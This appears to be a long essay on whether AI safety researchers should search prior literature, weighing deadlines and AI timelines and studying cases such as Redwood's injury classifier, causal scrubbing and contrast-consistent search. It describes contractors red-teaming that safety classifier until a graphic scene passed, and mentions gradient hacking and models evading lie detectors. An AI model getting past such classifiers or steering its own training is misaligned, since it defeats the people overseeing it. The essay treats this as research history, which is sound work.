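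The newest argument for searching first is that a researcher can ask an AI model for earlier work on a question and get a list with summaries in minutes. This makes it much harder to claim that checking takes too long. Nanda found that language models often beat novices but struggle to beat experts, so they may help most where a researcher's own judgement is weakest. He expected his advice on using them to become outdated quickly. A fast search may still miss relevant work, and one that misses the important paper may be worse than no search if the researcher then stops looking.

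### Where the positions part

Everyone here would let a researcher send a few messages to a model without searching first, and none of them wants a newcomer to read for months before touching an experiment. Their advice differs most for projects that last from a week to a few months. Four disagreements account for most of the difference:

1. Does a deadline favour searching or skipping? Both sides can appeal to scarce time, one to save the hours of reading and the other to save the months of repetition. Casper, Perez and Nanda all give reasons for their reading habits that would hold without any deadline.
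2. How often do researchers miss work that would have changed their project, and what does it cost them? Perez finds that apparent duplicates almost always differ in some way. Casper and Nanda regard accidental repetition as a common fault, at least in interpretability.
3. How much does a short search find? Perez's rule depends on a day being enough to tell whether a topic has a useful literature, and Nanda relies on AI tools to make the check both quick and good. If the day usually misses what matters, the choice is once again between a long review and none.
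4. What is duplicated work worth? Three days of accidental repetition can train a newcomer, and two groups with different vocabularies may together understand more than either would alone. Someone who counts these as real benefits will tolerate more missed papers than someone who sees only lost time.

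## Does a deadline change the balance?

Both sides of the dispute over searching are trying to save time, so a short calculation can show when each of them succeeds.

### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a researcher is planning a project of P working days. Let q be the chance that useful prior work exists. If it does, a search finds it with probability r, the search's recall, which is the share of the relevant prior work that it turns up. A find saves a fraction f of the project, perhaps because a published dataset replaces one the researcher would have had to build. On average, then, the search saves q × r × f × P days. If it takes s days, including the time to read what it turns up, it pays when

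q × r × f × P > s

As an illustration, let q be 0.2, f be 0.5 and P be 40, which means a one in five chance that somebody has published something that would halve an eight-week project. A one-day check with a recall of 0.6 saves 2.4 days on average, for a net gain of 1.4 days. A 15-day review with a recall of 0.95 saves 3.8 days on average, for a net loss of 11.2 days. Even perfect recall would save only four days, so more careful reading could not make the review worthwhile. These numbers are invented and don't show how much real searches find.

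In 88 of 100 such projects, the search takes a day and finds nothing, and in the other 12 it saves 20 days. A researcher who has done five such projects has a slightly better than even chance of never having seen a search save time. They could easily conclude from experience that searching is a waste of time, even though it saves time on average.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the project. For a three-day project, the one-day check saves only 0.18 days, or about an hour and a half, so it isn't worth a day. A one-hour check would still save time overall if its recall were above roughly 42 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the one-day check breaks even for a project of about 17 days, and the 15-day review for one of about 158 days. Perez's practice is roughly consistent with this. He sends a few messages to a model without reading anything first, but reads for a day before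 entering a new area.

For the 40-day project, the conclusion holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The one-day check still breaks even if the chance that useful work exists is only about 8 percent, or if that chance stays at 20 percent but the check finds only a quarter of such work.

Suppose the researcher comes to believe that transformative AI is two years away instead of twenty, and so values each working day ten times as much. The day spent searching is then worth ten times as much, but so are the 2.4 days the search saves, and the factor of ten cancels. Urgency alone is therefore no reason to skip a search that would otherwise have been worthwhile.

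The cancellation is only approximate, because a day saved next month is worth slightly less than a day spent today if AI might arrive in between. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive within a year, and that research will be pointless afterwards. The chance of it arriving during an eight-week project is then about 10 percent, which reduces the expected saving from 2.4 days to about 2.2. The check would not be worth doing only if the researcher thought AI was more likely than not to arrive before the project ended, and in that case they should probably not start the project.

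The inequality also omits some effects of searching. Finding a baseline in advance can make a result more convincing without shortening the project, so the inequality undercounts the benefit of searching. But a paper that looks relevant can also send a researcher in the wrong direction.

### One review for many projects

A 15-day review takes more time than it saves on one 40-day project, but a researcher who stays with a topic can reuse it. Over n similar projects, doing a one-day check before each gains 1.4n days, while doing one review at the start and no checks afterwards gains 3.8n − 15 days. The review gains more when 2.4n is greater than 15, which happens from the seventh project onwards. Seven projects take about 280 working days.

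Here the date does matter. A year has about 250 working days, enough for six of these projects, and over six projects the one-day checks save a little more than half a day compared with the review. Over three years, enough for 18 projects, the review saves about 28 days compared with the checks. Two researchers who disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive could therefore reasonably make different decisions about a thorough review, though both should do the one-day check.

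*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes the Horizon Task, a game psychologists use to study the same trade-off. Participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines whose average payouts they don't know. Each game lasts five or ten turns, and the experimenters dictate the first four, so the player has either one free choice or six. With one choice left, players should take the machine that looks better, because they will have no later turn to use what they learn. With six left, it can be worth trying the machine they know less about. The researcher with a one-year horizon is in a position closer to that of a player in the five-turn game.

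However, the review saves more time than it takes after a certain number of projects, and these can run at the same time. If seven colleagues start similar projects together and share one review, they recover the time spent on it within eight weeks. A laboratory that expects transformative AI in a year could therefore justify a review that would make no sense for one member working alone.

The review also goes out of date, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned about their own. Suppose its recall drops by five percentage points with each project because new papers keep appearing. It then breaks even only at the tenth project, after about 400 working days, and never gets much more than half a day ahead of the daily checks. When a literature changes this fast, the thorough review is hardly worth doing even for someone who expects to have decades, so the pace of change can matter more than when AI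 arrives.

### A project that must finish by a fixed date

When a deadline is a fixed date, a researcher may care more about finishing on time than about the average number of days saved. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists its winter 2027 programme as running from 19 January to 10 April, with 12 weeks of work at 40 hours a week, or about 60 working days. MATS extends some fellowships by six or twelve months, but a fellow cannot count on an extension.

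If the fellow's project needs 50 days, a one-day check cannot make it late. If it needs exactly 60, the check will make it late unless it saves at least a day of work. If it needs 70, the fellow would miss the deadline even without the check, and finding a shortcut in the literature may be the only way to finish on time.

Fellows rarely know in advance how long their project will take. Suppose it is equally likely to take anything from 40 to 80 days, and the other numbers are the same as in the earlier example. Without a search, half of the projects finish within 60 days. With the one-day check, about 54 percent do, because a find halves the work and guarantees that the project finishes, and this happens more often than the lost day makes a project miss the deadline. With the 15-day review, about 29 percent finish. A fixed deadline is a strong reason to avoid a long review and, in this example,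 a modest reason to do a short check.

In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) study a similar choice with an economic model. An entrepreneur has to solve a problem by a deadline and has one idea, which may be fundamentally flawed. She can work on the idea, which they call "doing", or look for an alternative, which they call "thinking". She needs time to turn an alternative into a solution, so one found just before the deadline is worthless.

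Carnehl and Schneider first consider a case in which effort has no downside and, given enough time, an alternative would be worth as much as success with the original idea. The entrepreneur should look for alternatives first and return to her own idea if she finds nothing by a certain point. If the deadline is very close, she should skip the search and try her own idea at once. Carnehl and Schneider compare this to a Hail Mary, the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game.

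An entrepreneur who is confident in her idea and wants to save effort may want to try it first, since she could finish early. But this lowers her chance of succeeding at all. In the version of the model that Carnehl and Schneider apply to startups, she would be more likely to meet the deadline if she moved all the work on her first idea to the end. They mention the founder of the startup Triangulate, who rushed to launch a product without researching what customers wanted and later considered this one of his main mistakes.

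The model also suggests that more time can lead people to start too soon. A later deadline never shortens the initial period of work on the first idea, and it can lengthen it. A tighter deadline can therefore push the entrepreneur to look for alternatives earlier, which is the opposite of what the argument for skipping the search assumes. She also looks for alternatives later if she is more confident in her first idea. Unless the deadline is short, this delay can reduce her overall chance of success even though the idea really is more likely to work.

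The entrepreneur in Carnehl and Schneider's model may spend a long time looking for an alternative, and reading prior work is only one way to find one. A quick check, by contrast, takes a day. The model is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. A researcher has time to use what a search finds if the deadline is three months away, but probably not if it is three days away.

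### Which step to do first

A researcher who decides to do both a search and a small experiment still has to choose which to do first. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, proposed a rule for such choices in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018). For projects in which every part must succeed, he recommends starting with the step that has the highest failure rate, so that a doomed project fails before it has used up much time. He used to do the easy parts first, and often had to scrap the whole plan when he met an obstacle in the hard part.

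Steinhardt assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment during a step, so failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The chance of working for a time t without a failure is then e^(−λt). This must equal p, the chance that the step succeeds, so λ = −ln(p)/t.

A search fits this scheme if the researcher counts finding prior work that makes the project unnecessary as a project failure. The table compares two checks with an experiment, again using invented numbers.

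| Step | Time | Chance of ending the project | Failure rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour check | 1/8 day | 8% | 0.667 |
| Three-day experiment | 3 days | 40% | 0.170 |
| One-day check | 1 day | 12% | 0.128 |

By Steinhardt's rule, the one-hour check should come first, then the experiment, then the one-day check. The 12 percent is the chance, from the earlier example, that useful work exists and the check finds it. Using that figure here overstates the value of the search, because most useful finds would shorten a project without ending it.

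If the researcher learns the outcome of each step only at its end, running the experiment before the one-day check takes 3.6 days on average, and the reverse order takes 3.64, a difference of about 20 minutes. If the experiment took more than four days with the same chance of failing, doing the check first would be faster.

Splitting the search makes a bigger difference. Suppose the one-hour check is the first hour of the one-day check and accounts for eight of the twelve percentage points. If that hour finds nothing, the rest of the day has a failure rate of only about 0.05, less than a third of the experiment's. The researcher should therefore search for an hour, run the experiment, and return to the literature if the project survives. Steinhardt gives similar advice about other steps, such as downloading a few thousand examples and looking at some by hand before preparing a whole dataset.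 He calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project before carrying out any part in full.

Failures do not always occur at a steady rate, and a researcher may not learn whether a step has failed until it ends. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, describe the older rule for that situation, which three researchers discovered independently in the 1960s. The rule orders steps by their cost divided by their chance of failing, smallest first. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review, still gives this as the best order when a single failure ends everything.

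The older rule gives the same order as Steinhardt's for the table, but the two rules can give different orders. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task with a 90 percent chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40 percent chance. The half-hour task should come first if failure shows only at the end, but the four-hour task should come first, by a narrow margin, if failure can show at any moment.

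Steinhardt warns that his numbers are made up and that nobody can estimate such probabilities well in practice. He sorts his own into rough categories, and even his estimates of task length, which he has practised, are off by about 30 percent on average. The difference between 0.128 and 0.170 is therefore too small to act on. The one-hour check's rate is about four times the experiment's, so it would still rank first even if the guesses were off by a factor of two.

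The rule also ignores that one step can make later ones faster. Steinhardt discusses this problem for software tools, where building a tool early speeds up everything that follows, but a researcher who waits will know better what it should do. Code or a dataset found in the literature also speeds up later work, and finding it takes much less time than building it from scratch, so his failure rate understates the value of looking for it.

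Neither ordering rule includes a deadline. A deadline matters when doing the steps one after another would take too long. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, in their model, running tests side by side is worthwhile only as a way to meet a deadline. Otherwise it is better to run them one at a time, since one failed test may make the next unnecessary. In the example, one person could do the one-day check while a colleague starts the experiment. If they stop as soon as the check ends the project, this takes 3.76 days of labour on average, compared with 3.6 for the experiment followed by the check. But the team finishes in 2.76 days on average instead of 3.6. A lone researcher can get much of the same benefit by asking an AI tool to search while the experiment runs.

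### Serial and parallel time

The calculations so far treat all working days as interchangeable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks some days are much harder to replace. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Serial work takes serial time, meaning calendar time that adding people cannot shorten.

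In Soares's toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them are in five-year pieces that different people can work on side by side. The other hundred are in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the world gets all 900 person-years of parallel research in return, because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time. Soares was arguing against safety research that also speeds up AI, and his model doesn't directly cover reading prior work. He thinks observing current AI systems is mostly parallel work and developing the right theoretical concepts is mostly serial.

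The philosopher Toby Ord had discussed a similar idea, which he called serial depth, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He felt less sure about this effect than about any other he considered. The examples he knew from business suggested starting perhaps a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's model.

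If the researcher stops everything else to do a search, it takes serial time because the whole project starts later. The search takes only parallel time if a colleague does it, or if it covers a later step while the current one is still running.

Whether duplicated work wastes serial time depends on who is waiting for the result. Suppose a team needs a dataset of labelled true and false statements to train a lie detector, and needs the detector to test whether a model learns to evade it. If the team spends eight weeks rebuilding a dataset that somebody has already published, both later steps start eight weeks late. But if another team knows about the published dataset and is already testing evasion, the field gets its answer on time and loses only the first team's labour.

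Economists have mostly studied the second kind of loss. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that duplicate research is "mostly worthless" because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. A second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing, whereas a second chair lets another person sit down. Growth models represent this loss with the stepping-on-toes parameter, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes. When the parameter is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. At 0.5, for instance, doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only about 41 percent.

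The effect on serial time can be larger for a team whose projects build on each other. Imagine five 40-day projects, each of which needs the result of the one before. Without searching, they take 200 days. A one-day check before each project adds five days in total and, on the earlier numbers, saves 12, so the chain takes 193 days on average. A 15-day review before each would raise the average to 256. Someone worried about serial time should therefore object strongly to the reviews but welcome the checks.

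*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports some measurements of both kinds of loss from an experiment with AI agents. The agents wrote a series of 40 papers on ways to prompt a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to do better on a set of 500 maths problems. The model initially scored 70.2 percent. When the agents had to read earlier papers in the series before starting a new one, the best score reached 78.2 percent. When they could not see those papers, it levelled off at just under 74 percent after about ten papers.

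Both groups could search the ordinary scientific literature, so the comparison shows the value of reading prior work on exactly the same task, where q is near 1. A typical safety project would probably gain less. Chance also played some part, since three further runs with access to the papers averaged 77.4 percent.

The same experiment shows that a team may sensibly accept some duplication when calendar time is scarcer than money or labour. Three groups of agents working at once, each able to read what the others had finished, reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while a single group needed 23. The three groups sometimes tried overlapping ideas, and the full run cost about $280 instead of $92. But they saved time partly by sharing their results, so the finding doesn't support ignoring what others have done.

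A search at the start also misses work that someone finishes later. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that shared a log of their attempts. One read the log when its session began, chose an improvement, and submitted it two minutes after the other agent had submitted the same one. Both versions got the same score. The agent would have seen the overlap if it had checked the log again just before submitting, but by then it had already done the work. On a project lasting months, a few minutes of checking every week or two could catch an overlap much earlier.

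### Whether a short timeline should set the plan

A researcher's planning horizon has little effect on whether a quick check for prior work is worthwhile, but it can determine whether a thorough review is. Anyone considering a thorough review therefore has to decide how much a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon should influence the plan.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Experts disagree widely, and many of them give a wide range of years themselves. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to a hundred years. He gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On that view, a book that takes five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value to the risk of being too late. Ord published these figures in March, before the AI Futures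 Project moved its forecasts to 2027. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

Planning for a range of dates can change the decision about a review. Suppose a researcher gives even odds that they have six months or three years left. In six months they can do three 40-day projects, and the 15-day review leaves them about 8 days worse off than daily checks would. In three years it leaves them about 28 days better off. The review therefore gains them about 10 days on average, although someone who planned only for the six months would reject it. But if its contents go out of date as quickly as in the earlier example, the gain over three years almost disappears and the review loses time on average.

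This calculation counts a day as equally valuable in both cases, which someone with short timelines may dispute. Forethought's January note on leverage estimates when a person's efforts matter most. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work on preventing AI takeover, it finds the highest leverage if full automation happens in two to ten years, with direct work towards the shorter end and funding towards the longer. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, it finds higher leverage if full automation takes more than ten years.

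In the note, Forethought argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. By its two estimates, the future is about 30 and 50 percent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A researcher should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by that much more in that scenario. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced researchers who can begin immediately, because a short timeline leaves no time to train others. It also warns that it might have reached a different ranking on another day.

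The people who might skip a search to save time are experienced and can start an experiment today, so Forethought's conclusion partly supports them. They may be right to choose projects that will matter if AI arrives soon, and to skip a thorough review that would take years to save as much time as it took. In the six-months-or-three-years example, the review stops being worthwhile only if a day in the short scenario is worth at least about 3.6 times as much as a day in the long one. Someone with very high leverage now might believe that, but it still wouldn't justify skipping a one-day check before an eight-week project, because the check uses and saves days in the same scenario.

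Vladimir Nesov questions whether short timelines should push people towards quick projects at all. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), he argues that AIs may be able to continue research that humans leave unfinished. People will be better able to direct those AIs if they already understand the line of research. Even a theory that humans would need decades to complete could therefore be worth starting now. He is thinking more of subjects such as decision theory than of interpretability, which could have practical uses sooner.

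Several readers disagreed. One guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, because every hour spent on it takes an hour from safety work on current systems. Another pointed out that the AI researchers would have to pursue the unfinished work, and that this might depend on whether an AI company's leaders took it seriously. A third did not expect the AI systems to be trustworthy enough to help. These are good reasons to be cautious about choosing such a project. But once a researcher has chosen it, even a tenfold drop in its value applies equally to the days spent searching for prior work and the days the search saves.

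If Nesov is right, a researcher might also want to leave a useful record for whoever continues the work. A summary of published papers would probably add little, since a future AI system could produce one itself. It would have more trouble reconstructing an approach that someone tried and abandoned without writing it down, or why they thought another approach was worth pursuing.

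## What missed prior work has cost safety research

The numbers in the last section were invented. Real cases could replace some of them, but researchers rarely publish accounts of projects that went badly, and even more rarely say how much of the delay they could have avoided by reading prior work. The best-documented case is from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent much of 2021 and 2022 trying to make a language model that would never describe an injury.

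### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for the catastrophic acts that a future AI system must never commit. One model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The team then improved the classifier by having people look for cases it got wrong and training it on them, a method called adversarial training.

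The attacks came in three rounds. In the first, contractors hand-wrote injurious passages that the classifier would accept. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Together the rounds produced almost 19,000 training examples.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Of the 2,447 injurious passages in a fresh test set of 100,033, the classifier missed two both before and after the training. The low failure rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of the harmless passages. Human raters still found the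 filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

Redwood had hoped for a classifier in which nobody could find a failure. In September 2022 the team wrote that it had fallen well short, and that its first announcement of the results had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one team member had written a graphic injury scene that the classifier rated 99.9 percent likely to be harmless.

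The team offered several explanations. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team had retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The model was also small and often failed because it didn't understand the passage.

In January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, discussed the project with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He said it went "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence on later work. He thinks the team was confused about some of the concepts and should have started with a one-month project, on the assumption that its first attempt at this kind of paper would be poor. Neither he nor the team named missed literature as a cause.

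### Would a literature review have saved the project?

In March 2023, an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood on an effective altruism forum. They called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial attacks without much success. On a standard benchmark, the best image classifiers still got fewer than half of the pictures right after an attacker had made almost imperceptible changes to them. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker could write anything. The critics thought that a more thorough literature review and some conversations with robustness specialists would probably have saved considerable time and money.

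However, Redwood knew of earlier work in the field. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, had co-written *Unrestricted adversarial examples* (2018), which is about the harder version that the critics had in mind. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who led the project, readily agrees that adversarial training is a standard technique. He says the project was new because it focused on one kind of catastrophe that must never happen on any input, and because it aimed for far higher reliability than academics usually do.

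One commenter thought that image classifiers, the critique's comparison, were less relevant than earlier projects in which people wrote text to fool language models, such as Meta's Adversarial NLI and Dynabench. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, agreed and recalled these two as the main examples at the time of the project. He had fooled Dynabench's sentiment model by hand in about ten minutes, but he needed Redwood's tools to fool Redwood's classifier. Another commenter strongly rejected the idea that Redwood's project duplicated Meta's work, and the first commenter agreed that it didn't.

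The project was neither a rediscovery nor plainly a duplicate. The critics' claim is that the literature contained a warning, and people can disagree about how researchers should respond to one. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood on the work that followed the paper, replied that anyone can make a failed ambitious project look doomed in hindsight. He said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected them to fail. He wrote that a random machine learning researcher would have told Redwood its goal wasn't feasible, and that he would not have counted that as a reason to drop it.

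The critics answered that they accepted the choice of problem but wanted a team entering such a well-studied area to bring a new approach, which more reading might have suggested. They also conceded that reading more beforehand could lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily, and so to experiment and learn less.

At least one useful paper came out after the project began in mid-2021. Ziegler and colleagues cite an October 2021 study, by Eric Wallace and others, of what happens when researchers repeat this kind of adversarial data collection over many rounds. Redwood later wished it had retrained frequently. A thorough review in the first week would have missed the study, but a short check every month or so could have caught it.

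A review would also have taken little time compared with the project. Shlegeris remembers about six full-time staff, and rising, in the first six months and four after that. Six people work about 750 days in six months, so a thorough review that took one of them 15 days would have used two percent of that time. With the last section's invented numbers, the review would have saved about 71 days on average. But if all six had waited for it, it would have used 90 days of staff time. A team this size should probably have had one person reading while the others started.

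### A few weeks lost to a known problem

Steinhardt thought that unfamiliarity with the literature had slowed Redwood down, and he is the only person close to the work who roughly estimated by how much. His estimate is for the follow-up work, when the team tried adversarial training in simpler settings where a computer could check the answers. The team made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. Steinhardt thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two.

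Some of the slowness came from not knowing the literature. His example was a problem that held the team up for a few weeks and turned out to be equivalent to a standard "gradient hacking" issue. He almost certainly meant gradient masking. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical danger in which a model deliberately steers its own training, whereas gradient masking is a well-known problem in research on adversarial attacks. Many attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change an input to increase the model's error fastest. A model can learn to make this signal useless without fixing its mistakes. The attacks then fail, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model has become robust.

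If "several months" means four and "a few weeks" means three, the team spent two or three months longer than Steinhardt thought necessary, and this one problem accounts for between a quarter and a third of the excess. It was only an example, so missed literature may account for more. But he blamed missed literature for only some of the slowness. He also thought the original project was wrong to pursue two ambitious goals at once: an attacker who can write anything and a definition of failure that only humans can apply. Redwood cared mostly about the first and had included the second somewhat arbitrarily. Overall, he thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem and executed it badly.

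The lost weeks also show the limits of a literature review, because a team can cite a paper about a problem and still fail to recognise the problem in a different setting. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 paper titled *Adversarial risk and the dangers of evaluating against weak attacks*, so Redwood already had a closely related warning in its bibliography. Someone who had worked on robustness for a few years might have spotted the problem in one conversation.

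Steinhardt thought, but wasn't certain, that the experience made Redwood care quite a bit more about related literature. He expected the team to be much faster a second time.

Inexperience is a better-supported explanation for why Redwood read too little than its expectation that transformative AI would arrive soon. The critics say that Redwood's leaders assumed such AI was near and that many of the staff agreed, but nobody involved has said that this was why they read less. The critics also complained that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers, and Shlegeris says much the same of the team's first project. He also describes pressure to grow. Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months and was competing with Anthropic for hires, so it wanted to look strong. People who argue from urgency also usually recommend quick, small experiments, and Redwood's first project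 was neither quick nor small.

### Superposition and entanglement

The examples of renamed and repeated work in Casper's 2023 posts come from interpretability. They vary a lot in how much the older and newer ideas overlap and in whether anyone lost time.

His longest example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an image model might react to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. Chris Olah and his collaborators described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. They used "superposition" for the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

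Machine learning researchers already had a literature on "entanglement". A network's representation is entangled if it mixes up separate things that vary in its data, such as an object's shape and the direction of the light, so that no single unit tracks just one of them. Casper traces the term to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others, and enough work followed to justify a survey. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had also already used the term "superposition" in 2016, to describe how the numerical representation of a word with several meanings combines the representations of each meaning. Casper concludes that many of the safety community's contributions on this subject are "not very novel".

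Entanglement and superposition overlap, but they aren't the same. Entanglement describes a mixed-up representation, whatever the cause. Superposition proposes one cause, that the network has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested this by training tiny networks and found that concepts share neurons mainly when each is rarely needed, which they could not have inferred from the older idea of entanglement alone.

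The group behind the 2020 article seems to have known about the older work, as Casper acknowledges. He points out that the article mentions the entanglement literature, though it cites none of it. A 2022 paper from the same circle discusses that literature much more thoroughly. Casper complains that two groups worked on the same problem under different names for several years, which made it harder for them to learn from each other.

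He doesn't identify a project that would have gone faster. The best candidate may be the 2016 paper on word meanings, because Arora and colleagues also separated the meanings again, using a technique called sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular for analyzing the internals of language models in 2023, use the same principle. But nobody has shown that ignorance of the paper held anyone up between 2020 and 2023. The people involved may have known about sparse coding and had other reasons for not trying it sooner.

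Casper has a more practical complaint about another 2022 paper from Anthropic, which introduced a component that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that each is more likely to represent a single concept. Researchers had long used this kind of competition to reduce entanglement, and even AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used a form of it. The paper contains little discussion of these earlier methods, and Casper thinks this makes the technique seem newer than it was. A search for prior work could have supplied baselines for testing whether the new component separated concepts any better than the old ones.

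The authors' background is enough to explain this, and urgency explains little of it. They wrote for a small community with its own vocabulary and started from what they saw inside their models.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Redwood took up interpretability after deciding that the injury project had gone well, a judgement Shlegeris thinks it made too early. It soon needed a way to check whether an explanation of a network's behaviour was correct, and in late 2022 it published a method for this in *Causal Scrubbing*. Atticus Geiger's group at Stanford had been publishing on the same question since 2020, under the name causal abstraction. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* informally explains their approach.

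Suppose a small network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6.

In the Stanford method, the researcher makes a swap that should change the answer. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activity of the chosen neurons, and pastes it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, those neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger's group calls this an interchange intervention. The researcher repeats it with many pairs of inputs and scores the hypothesis by the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

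In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes swaps that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is right. The researcher might copy the same neurons from a run on 2, 1 and 9, where the first two numbers also add up to 3. The network should still answer 6. If its performance gets worse after many such swaps, the hypothesis is incomplete.

A commenter on Casper's post suggested that Redwood had missed the Stanford work. A member of the Redwood team answered that they already knew the work when they wrote their post and thought their method was importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it. Because they knew of the earlier work, this case was not a rediscovery in the sense used here.

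It was harder to settle how different the methods were. A researcher developing a third approach listed four differences and judged them all to be implementation details of one idea. Another reader then pointed out that a Stanford paper from January 2023 had already removed most of those differences. The first researcher later decided that the swaps themselves differed more than he had thought. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* finds that each of three methods accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The theory has since grown to cover them all. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing and about ten other interpretability methods in a common language.

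If specialists needed months to work out how two methods were related, a newcomer could hardly have done it in an afternoon. But the newcomer could have found the Stanford papers and emailed the researchers who wrote them.

The missing citation caused readers some confusion, and a few people spent time writing a comparison. Missing the prior work may have wasted more time at Redwood. When Redwood applied causal scrubbing to explanations published over the years, the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris says this shook the team, and it was one of the reasons Redwood moved away from interpretability around the end of 2022. If the team had run the Stanford tests on the same explanations at the start of that year, it might have been disappointed several months sooner. This is speculative, since the methods can disagree and the team might have wanted its own test anyway.

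### Contrast-consistent search and earlier probes

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, is meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Ordinary probes learn to do this from statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels because people may not know the answers to questions that a very capable model can answer.

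Their probe instead looks at a statement and its negation, and uses the fact that exactly one of them is true. If it gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training tries to make this quantity small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would also make the first part zero. The total is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5.

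Casper thought the approach was promising and called his own objections nitpicks. He would have named it "contrastive probing" and described it as self-supervised, rather than unsupervised as the paper did, because it needs paired statements. His more serious objection was that the paper didn't engage with earlier research on probes, although others had already trained probes without labels.

Using logical consistency to look for truth was new, and Casper doesn't cite anyone who had done it before. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" uses the word "probe", so Burns and his co-authors obviously knew what one was. There is no sign that they wasted time. The harm is to later readers, who may not realise that they can look for similar methods, and their known weaknesses, under another name. Burns was a PhD student, so neither distance from academia nor a rush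 to beat transformative AI is an obvious explanation.

### Objections to the word "reinventing"

Several readers thought Casper had overstated his case. One objected to his comparison between mechanistic interpretability and program synthesis, the study of how to make computers write programs. Researchers who explain a network by describing the algorithm inside it are in effect writing a program that behaves like the network. Casper argued that program synthesis was a mature field, with textbooks that explain why the problem becomes so hard at larger scales. The reader found the connection possible but far from obvious, and called it "far too strong" to say that anyone was reinventing anything. Another reader voted strongly against the post because they thought reframing and even reinventing ideas was valuable, though that depends on what the second version adds. A third doubted that deception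 in AI systems is nearly the same problem as hidden triggers, because deception is a much fuzzier category.

A side discussion about causality shows that an apparent duplicate can turn out to be different work when someone checks. One reader saw the same insularity in finite factored sets, a theory of cause and effect from the safety community, and linked to a survey of academic work on the subject. A second reader looked at the survey and couldn't find the theory or anything like it. The first replied that they had meant only that the theories addressed the same question, not that they were the same. This fits Perez's experience with apparent duplicates.

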